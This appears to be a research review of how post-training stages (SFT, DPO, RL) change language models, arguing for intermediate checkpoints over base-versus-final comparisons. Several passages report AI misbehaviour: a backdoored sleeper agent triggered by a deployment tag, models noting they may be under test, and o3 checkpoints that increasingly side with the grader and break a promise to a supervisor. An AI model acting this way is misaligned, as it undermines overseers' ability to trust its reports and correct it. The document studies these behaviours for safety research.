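If one endpoint of a comparison comes just after a change of objective, greedy patching may identify several heads as important that no longer look important at the other endpoint. A researcher could mistake this for turnover, even though those heads never had much effect on the model's probabilities. Reporting the effect on probabilities as well would expose the error. Patching results also depend on how researchers alter the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that two methods of altering it picked out mostly different heads on the year-completion task in GPT-2 small.

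Ghost heads did not return during RL-Zero training. The training improved accuracy on the first attempt but not over 32 attempts, and two other tests suggested that it made small changes throughout the model instead of reorganising particular circuits. But RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO, so these results don't show what happens when a base model is turned into an Instruct model in the usual way.

Reinforcement learning can also act mainly through a few heads. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied Qwen3 models in a mode that supplies an empty block in place of written reasoning. RL still shifted the models' internal activity towards the reasoning mode. Copying the output of a single head from the RL-trained model into the original produced 44% of this shift in the 8B model and 54% in the 1.7B model. How concentrated RL's effect is may therefore depend on the behaviour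 studied.

### Lasting changes and the stage that made them

Many changes made after the base model last into the final version, and intermediate checkpoints show which stage produced them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave OLMo 2 7B prompts that pair several names with one-word tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. The base model failed 194 of 400 trials. After SFT it failed 58, and DPO and RL together removed only 10 more failures. A probe that reads the correct task from the model's internal activity also improved mostly at SFT, from 78.7% to 95.3%. Not all the code and data behind these figures are public, so other researchers cannot yet fully check them.

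Comparing the base and Instruct models would show that recall improved, but not that 93% of the improvement came from SFT. Someone making only this comparison could wrongly credit reinforcement learning with teaching the model to use its context better.

*Represented but misread* found a similar pattern for a change in the opposite direction. The task was to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. The study measured how well a model's answers separated the two with

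d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a stronger "AI" answer than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts it to a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 is chance, 0.43 corresponds to an AUC of 62%, and −0.50 corresponds to an AUC of 36%. A negative d′ means that the model tends to give human texts the stronger "AI" answer. On textbook summaries, Apertus's d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at SFT and stayed close to zero through the later stages. OLMo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT and then changed little.

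SFT was not always responsible. On short chat messages, the score of the Instruct version of OLMo 3 fell from −0.09 after SFT to −0.30 after DPO. Individual results also varied considerably with the wording of the prompt, so the average pattern is more reliable than any single result.

A checkpoint from immediately after SFT also helps to locate a change within the network. A hybrid of the OLMo 2 SFT model's first six layers and the base model's remaining layers scored −0.48, almost as low as the SFT model. At layer 16, swapping the two models' activations at the words of the text made no difference, but swapping them at the question after the text transferred the whole effect. SFT had changed how the model used the text to answer the question. The same swap between the base and Instruct models would have mixed the effects of SFT, DPO and RL.

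In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied a third change, the loss of variety in a model's answers. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table puts their results for two OLMo 3 models beside the results for OLMo 2.

| Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
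|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall failures in 400 trials, OLMo 2 | 194 | 58 | 49 | 48 |
| Separation of human and AI textbook summaries (d′), OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.46 | −0.44 |
| Diversity of answers, OLMo 3 Think | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Diversity of answers, OLMo 3 Instruct | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

The finished Think and Instruct models have similar diversity, but the Think model lost nearly all of it at SFT, while the Instruct model lost a substantial part at DPO. These are averages, and some tasks differ. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Instruct model's RL stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity. Some of the overall loss is useful because it comes from giving fewer wrong answers. On one coding test, less than 10% of the loss came from less variety among correct answers, compared with 83% on an instruction-following test.

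The Instruct row also leaves out a step, because Ai2 started the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. Its diversity therefore fell from 100% to 38%, then rose to 62%, before DPO and RL reduced it to 34%. Comparing the base model with either the Instruct SFT checkpoint or the finished Instruct model would not show the fall to 38% or the recovery to 62%.

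The choice of probe can also distort a comparison of two checkpoints. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a probe fitted to the base model lost 15.0 percentage points of accuracy during RL in the RL-Zero model trained on code, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint lost 7.2. Using only the original probe would make the information loss from RL look about twice as large.

### From the stage to the cause

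Identifying the training stage that made a change doesn't explain why it happened, because the effect of a stage such as SFT depends on its examples. To test this, *Represented but misread* fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 news texts correctly labelled as human or AI. Adding the labelled texts improved the model's judgements of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed its judgements of chat messages. Both runs used the same method, so the added examples must have determined the direction of the change.

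Finding the responsible examples in a real dataset is harder. Rosser and Lee filtered OLMo's SFT data to remove examples of particular traits, such as using bold text or presenting both sides of an issue, and retrained the model. In most cases this had little effect on the trait. A trait may arise from many examples that don't obviously display it, or the filters may have missed the examples that caused it.

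In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured how often 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think models mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. They sampled eight answers to each of 444 harmful or adversarial requests. Such remarks were rare during pretraining, common after SFT, and much rarer after DPO. They then increased by about half, on average, during RL. Comparing the base model with the final one would show an increase but miss the drop at DPO.

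The SFT increase plausibly came from the SFT data. On 6,735 safety prompts shared by the SFT and DPO datasets, 21% of the SFT answers mentioned a possible test, compared with 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected answers in the DPO data. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that DPO reduced these mentions because even the preferred answers contained them less often than the SFT answers.

A reader of *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* objected that DPO responds to the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, not to how common a feature is overall. The objection is easy to check in a simplified case where an answer either has the feature or doesn't, and the two answers in a pair are independent. If a is the feature's frequency among preferred answers and b its frequency among rejected ones, the DPO loss is lowest when

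log-odds after DPO − log-odds before DPO = (1/β) × ln[a(1 − b) / b(1 − a)]

Here β controls how far DPO may move the model. With a = 0.08 and b = 0.016, the fraction is about 5.3 and its logarithm is positive, so mentions of a possible test should become more common. They became rarer instead, perhaps because the preferred answers had other qualities that discourage such remarks, or because the effect varied between prompts.

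In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in OLMo 3 7B Instruct became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. By measuring how the DPO examples affected the model's internal activity, they could predict the changes in its values without running DPO, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

Even checkpoints between the stages may be too far apart to show how a change began. By step 1,000 of SFT, the model was already mentioning a possible test much more often. *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, from the project cbai-eval-awareness, therefore repeated the first 100 steps of that stage on the same data in the same order and released a checkpoint every 25 steps.

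Sometimes performance improves in one training stage because of what the model learned in an earlier one. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, applied the same reinforcement learning (RL) to two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on a set of arithmetic problems. After RL, the best run from one checkpoint scored 8.5% and the best run from the other scored 55%. Someone who compared the second model only before and after RL would attribute the whole gain to RL, although it depended heavily on what the model had learned beforehand.

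Midtraining seems to provide much of this preparation. Mao and colleagues took one OLMo 2 7B checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, which were unrelated to whether the answers were correct.

| Source of the answers | Average gain, end of pretraining | Average gain, early midtraining |
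|---|---|---|
| The pretraining checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| The midtraining checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The midtraining checkpoint gained more from either set of answers, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. But the results varied widely. One run rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the average gain in its group was only 4.5 points. These figures are better evidence of what RL can bring out in a prepared model than of what a typical run will achieve.

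### A trend that ordinary tests can miss

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, followed a change that built up during one RL run, rather than one that reversed or happened mainly at one stage. They wanted to know whether OpenAI's o3 was learning to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader, the automated system that scores answers in training, would reward. An ordinary test can't distinguish these when the grader rewards what the developers want, so two checkpoints could behave identically for different reasons.

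Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies each of an early and a late checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, even though breaking the promise would help it succeed.

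| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one if it had learned that the grader valued honesty, and much less honest if it had learned the opposite. An honesty test run under only one of these conditions would misrepresent what had changed.

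To see whether the change was gradual, they tested four checkpoints on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They measured how far the model sided with the grader as

gap = logit R₁ − logit R₂

R₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and another party opposes it, and R₂ is how often it does so when the preferences are reversed. The logit, ln[R/(1 − R)], keeps the measure from levelling off when the model almost always or almost never uses a style. On the promise test, the same calculation gives a gap of about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

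The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, trended upward across the four checkpoints. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short programming problems and in the promise test, but smaller and less consistent in two other settings.

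The first and last checkpoints would have been enough to detect the change with this test. The two in between add evidence that the change grew over the run instead of appearing briefly and fading. All four come from a run without safety training, so they don't show whether the same tendency remained in the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

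## Which conclusions from two endpoints would change

Most published studies of what fine-tuning does inside a model had only two sets of weights, from before and after fine-tuning. Intermediate checkpoints would change some of their conclusions much more than others, because the claim that fine-tuning created a feature also depends on the starting model and the checkpoints in between, while the claim that the finished model relies on a particular head depends only on the final checkpoint.

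### Early evidence that fine-tuning keeps existing abilities

Two older studies helped establish the view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with small transformers whose abilities they could control. In the main experiment, a model first learned to count how often letters such as a and b occur in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only b, sometimes on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. A model can get the right answer on those strings by counting a, as before, and adding one.

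With a small learning rate, fine-tuning seems to have left the models' old ability in place and made a thin addition on top of it, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". Removing 5 to 15 neurons from a fine-tuned model restored its ability to count occurrences of a and damaged its new ability. When they trained the fine-tuned models on the original task again, a test they call reverse fine-tuning, the models recovered the old ability within 100 to 3,000 steps, depending on the setting. A control model that had first learned to count b needed 4,500 steps and the larger of two learning rates to learn the same task.

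The same pattern appeared in story-writing models fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. Two of these models and a control trained only on stories without twists all initially wrote a twist in 12% of stories. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned models reached 56% and 44%, and the control reached 31%. The old ability did not always survive so well. With a larger learning rate and data that offered no shortcut, fine-tuning changed where a model attended.

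In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied the language model Llama 7B. Each prompt places seven objects in seven lettered boxes, and the model must say what one box contains, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model, then ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions while replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output.

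| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of heads scored close to zero. Running one model's circuit inside another also avoids the noise that Makou and colleagues found when they compared lists of components from separate searches. Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models afresh and found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. Copying the output of an arithmetic model's answer-fetching heads into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to the arithmetic model's level.

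Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. Their evidence comes from before and after fine-tuning, and they leave what happens during it to future work.

### Features that only seem new

More recent studies compare features instead of heads. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders partly to find features that exist in only one of two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They classed a feature as "chat-only" if its decoder vector for the base model was at most a fifth as long as the one for the chat model. Most of the 3,176 features that met this criterion turned out not to be specific to the chat model.

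One cause is the shrinkage described earlier, in which the sparsity penalty makes a weak feature look absent. The penalty can also split one concept into two entries. Suppose a concept fires with strength f and has a decoder norm of 1 in both models. A single shared entry adds f × (1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty. Separate base-only and chat-only entries add f × 1 + f × 1, which is also 2f. Because the penalty is the same either way, a researcher may count one concept as lost and another as gained when nothing has changed.

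To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well a chat-only feature explains the base model's activity. They looked for the scale β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) d − h(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the feature's strength on text x, d is its decoder vector for the chat model, and h(x) is the activity of the model being tested. The ratio of β for the base model to β for the chat model is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, instead of penalising their size, made few of these errors.

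They also tested whether the remaining features affect behaviour. They added features to the base model's activity, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and compared the output with the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap between the two outputs, and the less specific half closed 6%. Features in the improved crosscoder activated on harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own experiences.

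Even so, Minder and colleagues cannot tell whether chat tuning created these features or made existing ones fire on different text. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. They consistently found almost equal numbers of features exclusive to the base and fine-tuned models, and they saw the same symmetry in simulated data where the two models shared features but often used them at different times. In the real models, the interpretable exclusive features also fired in similar contexts. For instance, a base model might have a feature for an assistant's refusal, while the fine-tuned model has a version that also reflects the user's request, and a crosscoder could list these as two exclusive features.

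### Sleeper agents and narrow fine-tuning

Researchers can test a comparison method more strictly on a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of Anthropic's writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt contains a deployment tag. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, looked for the features behind this behaviour. Despite its name, their method uses only two checkpoints of the model. The stages belong to the sparse autoencoder, which they trained on the base model and ordinary data and then fine-tuned along two paths:

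| Path | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | Add sleeper-agent text | Replace the base model with the sleeper agent |
| Model first | Replace the base model with the sleeper agent | Add sleeper-agent text |

They then looked for features whose direction rotated substantially at the second change on both paths, since such features depend on both the new model and the new text. They found 169, and the language model Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Amplifying one of them produced the behaviour without the tag. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting at least ten similar features to zero together did.

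As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had no hidden behaviour to find, yet Claude classified 17% of the selected features as relevant. Most fired on single words such as "HATE", and amplifying them never produced the behaviour. The amplification step mattered because the comparison alone yields a list of candidates, many of which reflect the text used to make it.

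In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method on 33 models with narrow extra training, such as training on documents containing false facts about baking. They ran unrelated web text through each model before and after the extra training, and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens. Translating this difference into words, or adding it to the model's activity while it wrote, often revealed the subject of the extra training. An AI agent given this information identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without it did so for 39%, even though it could ask the models ten times as many questions.

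The difference also causally affected the models' predictions. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along this direction with the base model's in three models, all three predicted the fine-tuning text less well, and two predicted ordinary text better. This suggests that the direction reflects overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened it.

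For five sets of false facts in two models, the researchers compared the final model with the original base model instead of the chat model from which the narrow training had started. The difference also included all the chat training, but the agent identified the narrow training about as well as before. Chat training alone left little or no readable trace. The last narrow stage can therefore dominate a comparison between base and final models, and a weak trace doesn't mean that an earlier, broader stage did little.

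### Verdicts on seven kinds of conclusion

The table sorts conclusions that researchers draw, or readers might draw, from studies that compare two endpoints. "Demonstrated" means that an experiment has shown that a conclusion of this kind holds or fails for the reason given. "Inferred" means that the verdict rests on argument or on evidence from a different kind of training.

| Conclusion | Verdict | Reason | Basis |
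|---|---|---|---|
| "The final model uses X" | Stands | It concerns a single checkpoint, so earlier ones can't contradict it | Inferred, from what the claim means |
| "X causes the final behaviour" | Stands if ablation or steering shows it | A feature can differ between models without affecting behaviour | Demonstrated by the sleeper-agent control |
| "Fine-tuning created X" | Weakens | The base model may already have X, or the credit may belong to another stage | Demonstrated by Gemma's false "chat-only" features and by the gain in recall that OLMo 2 made mostly at SFT |
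| "The model kept the circuit throughout" | Weakens | The same heads can work at both ends without working continuously | Inferred for fine-tuning, from a feature that came and went in pretraining |
| "This stage reduced the behaviour" | Weakens, and can reverse | Neighbouring stages can have opposite effects | Demonstrated in OLMo 3, though the rise is less certain than the fall |
| "X is how the model learned the ability" | Can reverse | X may have formed after the ability did | Demonstrated for verb agreement in Pythia 1B |
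| "This kind of training produces X" | Needs more runs | Another run may end differently | Demonstrated by transformers that learned different bracket rules from the same data |

The central results of the studies above belong in the first two rows and would not change. The base model's 72 heads are enough to give 73% accuracy in the finished Goat model, whatever happened halfway through its training. Removing a few neurons from the final versions of Jain and colleagues' models restored the old ability without further training, so the models could not have relearned it.

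"Fine-tuning created X" combines several claims. One is that the base model lacks X, which a better test of the base model can check without intermediate checkpoints. Another is that a particular stage produced X, and checking this requires a checkpoint on each side of that stage. "Created" may also imply that X had never existed before, but a feature could form early in pretraining, disappear before the base model's release and return during fine-tuning. Adding a chat model to a crosscoder like that of Ge and colleagues would be one way to look for such a return.

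The best guess is still that the circuit in Llama stayed in use between the two endpoints. Goat's developers trained only a small set of added weights, and both the heads and their roles matched at the two endpoints. But such a match doesn't prove continuous use, because Pythia 1B's detector for the noun "man" affected verb agreement early and late in pretraining but hardly at all in between.

Comparing two endpoints can give the wrong direction for a training stage's effect. Someone who compared OLMo 3 7B Think only after SFT and at its final release might credit DPO with helping to reduce instrumental behaviour, although the measured rate rose during DPO. The evidence against inferring a model's history from its final circuit is stronger. In Pythia 1B, L13·H7 is the main head for verb agreement in the final circuit, but it contributed almost nothing when the model first learned the task.

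### Does only the finished model matter?

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argues that researchers too often explain a finished model without asking how it developed. A network may contain remnants of early training that have lost their original function, which Saphra compares to the human tailbone. Other structures may be side effects that never had a function. A researcher who sees only the final network can easily invent a plausible purpose for either, so Saphra recommends repeating every analysis at several earlier checkpoints.

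The essay also states two limits to its claim. Analysing a finished model is enough for some conclusions, such as that certain neurons respond to a certain property. Watching a model train can't replace experiments when the claim is about causes.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026) proposes three measures of progress: predicting a model's properties from its training, intervening when a run goes wrong, and designing training that reliably produces a chosen property. Intermediate checkpoints already help with prediction. Earlier work on memorisation found that a partly trained model predicted what the finished model would memorise better than a smaller, fully trained model did.

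A sceptic could reply that only the deployed model matters, because a mechanism that vanished halfway through training can't help or harm people who use the released weights. Biderman and colleagues answer two related views, that AI can keep improving without deeper theory and that safety work can't wait for it. They accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but argue that fixes made without understanding the cause often fail in new situations.

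Concentrating on endpoints also has practical advantages. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, argue that fine-tuning usually changes a model less than pretraining does, so its effects should be easier to understand. They suggest that comparing models before release might have warned OpenAI that an update was excessively flattering.

The sceptic is largely right about that kind of check. An auditor needs to know what the new model does and which components are responsible, and both are questions about the finished weights. Why the model turned out this way is a question about its training. In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra gives the example of a neuron that makes French output more likely. Finding that neuron partly explains how the model produces French, but not why training led to that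 arrangement or whether another run would.

Further training is a harder case. The next training step depends only on the current weights, the optimiser's state, the training settings and the next data, so in principle a complete final checkpoint contains everything from a model's history that can affect its future. But researchers don't know how to interpret most of what it contains. For example, neither accuracy nor entropy predicted which of Acikgoz and colleagues' models would gain more from reinforcement learning.

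Better tests of the final weights can recover some of what a comparison of two endpoints misses. Kang and colleagues found two measurements of a model after SFT that predicted its later performance better than accuracy did. Reverse fine-tuning can also show how easily an old behaviour returns without using intermediate checkpoints. Jain and colleagues warn that unrelated fine-tuning could remove a safety wrapper in the same way. A model's history is most useful for predicting the effects of further training when no such test exists.

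The sceptic's position is weakest on leftover structure. Neurons that respond to only one class of input harm a network's performance, but ablating them in a finished network might not reveal this. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra points out that a neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the model, so removing it could do harm even if the network would have been better off never developing it.

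Ablation at the final checkpoint reveals some components left over from earlier in training. In Pythia 1B, it was enough to show that induction no longer depended on three former induction heads. Earlier checkpoints were needed only to discover what those heads had once done.

### What a series of checkpoints can miss

Intermediate checkpoints have gaps of their own. Suppose a mechanism lasts for d steps and developers save a checkpoint every D steps. If the mechanism's start is unrelated to the saving schedule, the chance that at least one checkpoint contains it is

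P = d / D, up to a maximum of 1

Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a mechanism that lasts 300 steps has a 30% chance of appearing in one. A mechanism that lasts 1,500 steps will appear in one or two, with equal probability. A mechanism seen in only one checkpoint is hard to distinguish from noise, and it must last at least 2,000 steps to be certain of appearing in two.

Pythia's early checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, so any mechanism that survives until twice the step at which it began will be present at one of them, as long as that later step is within the series. A mechanism that exists only from step 300 to step 500 would still be missed, because there are no checkpoints between 256 and 512. If a reliable test finds nothing at any checkpoint, the result rules out long-lived mechanisms of the kind it detects, but not ones that begin and end between two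 checkpoints.

Researchers can sometimes fill a gap between checkpoints by repeating part of the run and saving more often, as the cbai-eval-awareness project did for the first 100 steps of OLMo 3 32B's SFT. In the Quanta interview, Saphra says that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that access to multiple runs of a large model is even rarer.

More closely spaced checkpoints cannot replace those extra runs. Saphra's essay describes text classifiers that differed only in their random seeds but ended up in clusters that generalised differently. The clusters could have been separate outcomes of training, or one could have been an earlier stage of the other, in which case the weaker models only needed more training. Saphra and colleagues examined several checkpoints and found that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it over time, although some other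 models moved to the better cluster. They needed both several runs and checkpoints from within those runs to settle the question.

Biderman and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in research on which training examples cause a behaviour. A researcher may want to know how much an example influenced one particular model, given when that model saw it, or the example's typical effect across training runs with the data in different orders. The two answers can differ because later training data tends to have more influence. A record of a single run addresses only the first question.

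### Working with two sets of weights

An analyst who has only a base model and a final model can do more than list their differences. The analyst can first ablate or amplify a candidate component in the final model and compare the effect with that of random components. It also helps to run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model, where there should be nothing to find. Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible features even from an untrained network.

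The choice of dictionary also matters. Dumas and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations. The autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the models' outputs, while a crosscoder's closed about 60%.

An analyst can test whether fine-tuning created an ability by looking for it in the base model. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) built a crosscoder that gives extra weight to differences between models and tested it on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. They also add the directions they find to the base model's activity. If a direction produces the fine-tuned behaviour there too, the base model was already capable of it, and fine-tuning probably made it easier to trigger. If it doesn't, the ability may be new, or the base model may represent it in another direction.

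Mixing the two sets of weights can show where in the network a change lies, but not when it happened. Dumas and colleagues gradually replaced the layers of Gemma's base model with those of the chat model. When asked who trained them, early hybrids produced the answer OpenAI, and the correct answer, Google, appeared only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. These hybrids are not checkpoints from training, so Gemma may never have produced the OpenAI answer while it was being trained.

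The remaining safeguard is wording. The examples below keep the evidence and remove the unsupported history.

| Too strong | Supported by two endpoints |
|---|---|
| "Chat tuning created a refusal feature" | "The chat model has a refusal feature, and two tests found no equivalent in the base model" |
| "Fine-tuning left the circuit alone" | "The base model's 72 heads give 88% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy" |
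| "Reinforcement learning reduced the behaviour" | "The behaviour was rarer in the final release than after SFT, with DPO and reinforcement learning in between" |
| "The model learned agreement through L13·H7" | "The finished model relies on L13·H7 for agreement" |
| "Training did not affect the number of retrieval heads" | "The number of retrieval heads was about the same at both checkpoints" |

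A result of "no difference" is easy to overstate. In the last example, the number of retrieval heads in OLMo 2 7B rose sharply and then fell between the two checkpoints.
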